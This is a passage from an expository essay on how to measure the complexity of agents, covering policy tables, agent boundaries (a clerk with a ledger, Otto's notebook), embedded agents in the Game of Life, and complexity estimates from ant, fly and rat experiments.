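| Kosoy's g | Every agent, though it is infinite for AIXI | A fixed game, since each agent gets the goal and prior that suit it best. Coin-toss lists score highly unless the prior term changes |
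| Closeness to a best policy | Agents within ε of it | Any order among those that pass. With long-run success, no proof that a program is among them |
| Complexity of the first n decisions | Every deterministic policy | A single number. Curves can cross forever, and K-trivial agents look like programs |
| Program length with an oracle | Policies that the oracle can compute | Independence from the choice of oracle, which can reverse the order |
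| Shortest definition in arithmetic | Policies that arithmetic can define | Any connection with running the agent. A richer language covers more agents |
| Level in the arithmetical hierarchy | Policies that arithmetic can define | All differences within a level, including those between program agents |

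## People, animals and other agents without source code

The proof that AIXI has no program starts from AIXI's exact definition. No such proof exists for a person, a rat or an ant, because nobody has an exact definition of what they would do. A better theory of the brain could still supply a program for a person.

### A finite life fits in a table

Suppose a woman sits at a screen for an hour. Every second she sees a red or a green light and then presses a left or a right key. The number of entries in her policy doubles each second, from two for the first to 2^3,600 for the last, for a total of about 10^1,084. If she never randomises, each entry takes one bit, and some program contains the whole table.

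If she does randomise, a single probability that no program can compute to arbitrary precision would strictly make her a non-program agent, even for an hour. But rounding every probability to 32 binary digits changes the chance of each press by less than 2^(−32), so over 3,600 presses it changes the chance of any outcome by less than one in a million. No hour-long experiment could reliably distinguish her from the rounded table.

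Such a table exists for any agent with a finite number of rounds, distinguishable inputs and distinguishable actions. That includes a thermostat, a person over a whole lifetime and AIXI stopped after an hour, so we learn little about an agent's complexity from the table's existence. It gives the same upper bound, about 10^1,084 bits, for the woman at the screen and for somebody who always presses left.

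A model of the woman would give a much lower upper bound. Suppose that 10^15 bits describe her brain and body well enough for a program containing the laws of physics to predict every press. Her K(π) is then at most 10^15 bits plus the length of that program. The 10^15 figure is invented, but any plausible replacement is tiny beside 10^1,084. Her K(π) could also be far below this bound, because her presses might follow a rule that fits in a few hundred bits.

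### Where the agent ends

We have to decide what belongs to the agent before we can look for a shorter program. For example, a clerk might have a ledger of 10,000 numbered lines, each marked "yes" or "no" by a coin toss. In one day, 50 customers each ask about a line picked at random, and the clerk looks it up and reads out the answer. We can assume that the instructions for finding and reading a line take 500 bits.

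| What counts as the agent | What goes in and out | Approximate complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Questions and pages in, page turns and answers out | 500 bits |
| The clerk and the ledger | Questions in, answers out | 10,000 to 10,500 bits |
| The clerk, the ledger and the day's customers | Nothing in, the day's questions and answers out | At most 714 bits plus a little code |

Adding the ledger to the agent raises the complexity about twentyfold, because the agent now has to answer any question without outside help. The complexity falls again if the customers are added too, because the agent then receives no input. Its policy is a single list of 50 line numbers, at 13.3 bits each, and 50 answers, and the lines that nobody asked about no longer count towards the complexity.

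Where we draw an agent's boundary can also reverse the order of two agents. A second clerk has memorised a ledger of 3,000 lines and works without a book, so her complexity is about 3,500 bits whether or not we count the things on her desk. She is more complex than the first clerk if we count only what is inside each clerk's body, but less complex if we also count the first clerk's ledger. The complexity required for a perfect score also depends on the boundary, since 500 bits are enough when the ledger is part of the game, and about 10,000 are necessary when it is not.

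A similar choice is whether to measure the brain alone or the body as well. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *How much brainpower do we really need*, researchers made a simulated agent walk in a particular way on six legs with the equivalent of 65 neurons, because its controller relied on the body's mechanics. They estimated that the traditional approach, which ignores those mechanics, would need far more. Measuring only the brain would make the agent seem simple, because it would leave out the springs and joints that do much to produce the walk.

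Tools raise the question for people too. Philosophers often discuss Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory who uses a notebook to look up what others remember. *Re: Technology and the Future of Persons*, a forum discussion, takes up the objection that a person extended in this way is not an agent, only a system of diverse and fluctuating parts. One reply is that the notebook is fairly stable, since Otto does not rewrite it every day. That is a fair answer for the notebook, but if stability is the test, the multiplication table and the English language would also count as parts of the person. Much of what an educated adult can do would then depend on text that millions of people share.

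### Unseen situations, fine detail and physics

The woman at the screen sees only one sequence of lights, so her hour fills in 3,600 of the table's 10^1,084 entries. The others describe what she would have done in other situations. Nobody can check them by running the hour again, because she would remember the first time. A measurer has to decide which of these situations count, and then needs a theory of her behaviour to fill in their entries. If the measurer instead left them blank and chose the shortest program that fits the record, the result could never exceed 3,600 bits by more than a constant, however complex she was, because a program can list her presses.

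The measurer also decides how finely to divide inputs and actions. *Expressivity in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2018) compares modern robots with *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, using one model based on the worm's anatomy and another based on how it moves on agar. An anatomical model can allow postures that a worm on agar never adopts, so the two models may give different estimates of how much the animal can do.

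Recording more detail doesn't always make an agent count as more complex. If we record how hard the woman presses to a thousandth of a newton, most of the extra digits may come from tremor. A table that reproduces those digits is enormous, but a policy that gives only their probabilities may be short. Recording too little detail can hide a simple rule. If she presses left for dark red and right for light red, but the record lists both shades as "red", her choices look random.

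The table argument holds whether or not physics is computable, but the bound of 10^15 bits depends on physics being computable, because it requires a program that can calculate what the brain and body will do. If physics were uncomputable, a person who lived forever could be a non-program agent in the full sense, though no finite set of observations could prove it.

### An agent that its environment computes

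All the measurements so far treat the agent and its environment as two separate machines that exchange messages. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite both, while an outside device still computes the agent's next step. They then remove that device, so the environment computes the agent along with everything else.

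Let π₁ be the bits in the agent's region at the start and π_t the bits there at step t. The environment, ρ, gives the probability of each π_t once the earlier ones are known. A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and the weights γ_t, which add up to 1, determine how much each step counts. The value of a history is

V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)],

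where the sum runs over everything the region could contain at step t. The best agent is the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value. Without a limit on length, the best starting pattern might be infinitely long. After the first step, the environment alone determines how large the agent becomes and how much computing it can do.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all change by one rule. The agent starts as a square of l cells and scores for as long as a chosen pattern, its "heart", survives. If the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells and the rest of the grid is empty, four bits are enough for a perfect score, because such a block never changes. The agent may need a far larger square if it has to avoid gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and may destroy the heart.

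For an agent with no outside computer, one kind of required complexity can then be defined as the smallest l at which some starting pattern reaches a given score. Unlike k(x), it counts raw bits, including blank cells. It also assigns performance to the bits rather than to the policy. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment that can read the agent's code can give one agent nothing and every other agent the full reward. Two programs for the same policy can therefore earn different scores, and K(π), which ignores how the program is written, no longer determines what is being scored.

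For a person, l depends on when the measurement starts. A fertilised egg, a newborn and the adult at the screen are different starting patterns for the same later hour. Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish once they interact, and they leave "What is an agent?" as an open question. They also concede that people know very little about ρ, which for us is the universe.

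### A bounded automaton in an unbounded world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the boundary between an agent and its environment is well defined. It considers worlds that can simulate any program and in which every cell follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent in such a world consists of input cells, output cells and internal cells. The paper proves that if the internal cells depend only on themselves and the input cells over some fixed number of steps, then the agent follows a policy with memory, and the rest of the world is an environment it can only partly observe.

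We can bound the complexity of such an agent directly. If it has 100 internal cells with two possible values each, a program can play its policy by storing the 100 starting values, the layout of the cells and the world's rule. The complexity of the policy, K(π), is therefore at most 100 bits plus the bits needed to describe the layout and the rule.

People don't clearly meet the condition, because alcohol, a fever or a blow to the head changes the brain without passing through the eyes or ears. Counting all these as inputs would make a list with no obvious end. The account also assumes that a program can compute the world's next state reasonably quickly, so it cannot help settle whether physics is computable.

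Lewandowski and colleagues then define an agent's interactivity over the next T rounds as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always plays up scores about zero because its future is simple. One that tosses coins scores about zero because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent that repeats a list of 1,000 coin tosses scores about 1,000 bits once it has played the list through, since its future is complex but its past contains all of it.

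Under one proposed bound, an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agent generates its behaviour by itself, which is correct if it observes only its own actions. But if an agent repeatedly observes the same sequence of a million random bits and copies each one, it needs only one internal state, yet its interactivity is about a million bits. The constant then has to include all the information the world supplies, so the measure reveals little about the agent.

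Since no algorithm can compute K, the experiments use prediction errors instead. One predictor keeps learning while another stays fixed, and the agent's score is the difference between their errors. A neural network received only its own last action as input and had to keep producing actions that the learning predictor could predict and the fixed one could not. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept doing this and improved markedly with more layers, but networks with a standard nonlinear step between layers did not. The score can be computed for any artificial agent set up in this way, but it depends on the chosen predictor, and nobody has applied it to an animal.

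### Ants, flies and rats

Research on animals usually starts from recorded behaviour. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023) estimates the complexity of records from three earlier experiments. In one, scout ants found syrup at the end of a maze with two to six forks and returned to their foraging team. The experimenters measured how long each scout took to communicate the route to the team. Each route is written as a string of 0s for right turns and 1s for left turns.

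Zenil and colleagues estimate a string's complexity with the method that Vitányi criticised, taking the negative base-2 logarithm of how often small Turing machines print the string. For 15 routes, the estimates correlated at 0.82 with the ants' times, compared with 0.62 for Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each turn occurs.

Longer routes explain part of this. The correlation of 0.82 comes from the logarithms of the times, and on that scale the number of turns alone has a correlation of 0.68. Routes of equal length are a fairer test:

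| Six-turn route | Mean time in seconds | Estimated complexity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 88 | 5 |
| 111111 | 90 | 5 |
| 101010 | 130 | 8 |
| 010101 | 135 | 8 |
| 010001 | 180 | 8 |
| 101101 | 200 | 8 |
| 001000 | 220 | 7 |

Regular routes took less time, which supports the idea that ants pass on simple routes more efficiently. But the route that took longest has a lower complexity estimate than the two alternating ones, and differences of a few bits are far smaller than the constant in the theorem behind the method.

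These numbers also describe the routes, not the ants. The experimenters' random placement of the syrup determined which string a scout had to report. A scout could communicate every route in the table by following one short rule, "report the turns in order".

Zenil and colleagues split longer records into short blocks. They add up the estimate for each distinct block and the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. They applied their methods to fruit flies that tried to turn left or right while tethered in a flight simulator for up to 30 minutes. Flies in a featureless arena produced less random records than flies that saw a single stripe or a uniform pattern.

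In the third experiment, 12 rats chose between a left and a right hole and earned a reward when a computer failed to predict the choice. Against the weakest of three prediction algorithms, the rats typically needed 100 to 300 trials to find a pattern that kept winning, and their choices then became simpler. Against the strongest, their choices continued to look random.

The same short policy could produce a simple record or a complex one. For example, the rule "repeat any pattern that keeps winning, and toss a coin when none does" produces a repetitive record against a weak predictor, but a record that no program can shorten much against a strong one. The policy itself is simple in both cases, because a short program can compute its probabilities. A complex agent can also leave a simple record, as when a chess master with years of training plays only opponents who resign after the first move.

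For an agent that never randomises, a record does give a lower bound in principle. Run on the agent's observations, a program for its policy reproduces its moves, so

K(moves, given the observations) ≤ K(π) + c.

This inequality is hard to use in practice. Compressors give only upper bounds on the left-hand side, and the Turing machine counts are too rough to give a reliable lower bound. The inequality also fails for agents that toss coins, and nobody knows how random an animal's moves are. A record that compresses well is still good evidence against pure coin tossing. The fly data support that conclusion but don't give a value of K for the fly.

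### Comparing agents by what they can do

Ben Baker and Sonia Roberts avoid programs in *Understanding Agent Complexity Through Affordances* (2025), a philosophical paper listed on PhilPapers. They count as an agent any system whose behaviour we can explain well by attributing goals and intentional states, such as beliefs, to it. They argue that complex behaviour comes from the interaction of body, environment and cognition, so it is a mistake to measure only the brain or the program.

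Baker and Roberts compare agents by the range of affordances they can exploit. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. For example, a branch affords perching to a sparrow but not to a cow. Baker and Roberts distinguish a cognitive from a behavioural dimension. Both matter because an animal can use buried food, for instance, only if it can dig and can also remember or work out where to dig.

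This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by K(π). The noughts-and-crosses player's 31,700 bits of favourite openings add almost nothing to its range, while fitting a robot with a gripper could open up many new actions and add only a few lines to its program. The account also fits the clerk more naturally than program length does, because a ledger within reach affects what the clerk can do, whether it counts as part of the clerk or part of the environment.

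Baker and Roberts accept that the question of which agent is more complex sometimes has no definite answer. For example, each of two agents may be able to do things the other cannot, just as two agents can have score profiles where neither dominates the other. They apply their framework to *C. elegans* and RHex, a six-legged robot. *Expressivity in Natural and Artificial Systems* also compares the worm with robots, but it plots the robots by their mechanical complexity and the number of transistors in their processors. A transistor count is easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure what the robot can do with those transistors.

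Affordances are harder to count, because climbing a kerb and climbing a stair could be one affordance or two, and finer distinctions can raise one agent's total more than another's. The comparison is safest when one agent can do everything another can and more, because there is then no need to count. Otherwise the measurer again has to decide how finely to divide actions, as with the woman at the screen.
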